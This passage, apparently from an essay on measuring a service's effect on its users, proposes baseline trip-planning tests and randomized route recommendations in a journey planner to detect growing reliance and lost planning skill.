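The rest of the index would need a record of what people could do and what they valued before they started using the service. The operator of a journey planner could collect some of this by asking new users to plan ten trips on their own and say what mattered most to them. The operator could then randomly vary which of two equally good routes the planner recommended, and repeat both tests every few months. Comparing the results would show whether people relied on the planner more and whether they could still plan a trip without it.
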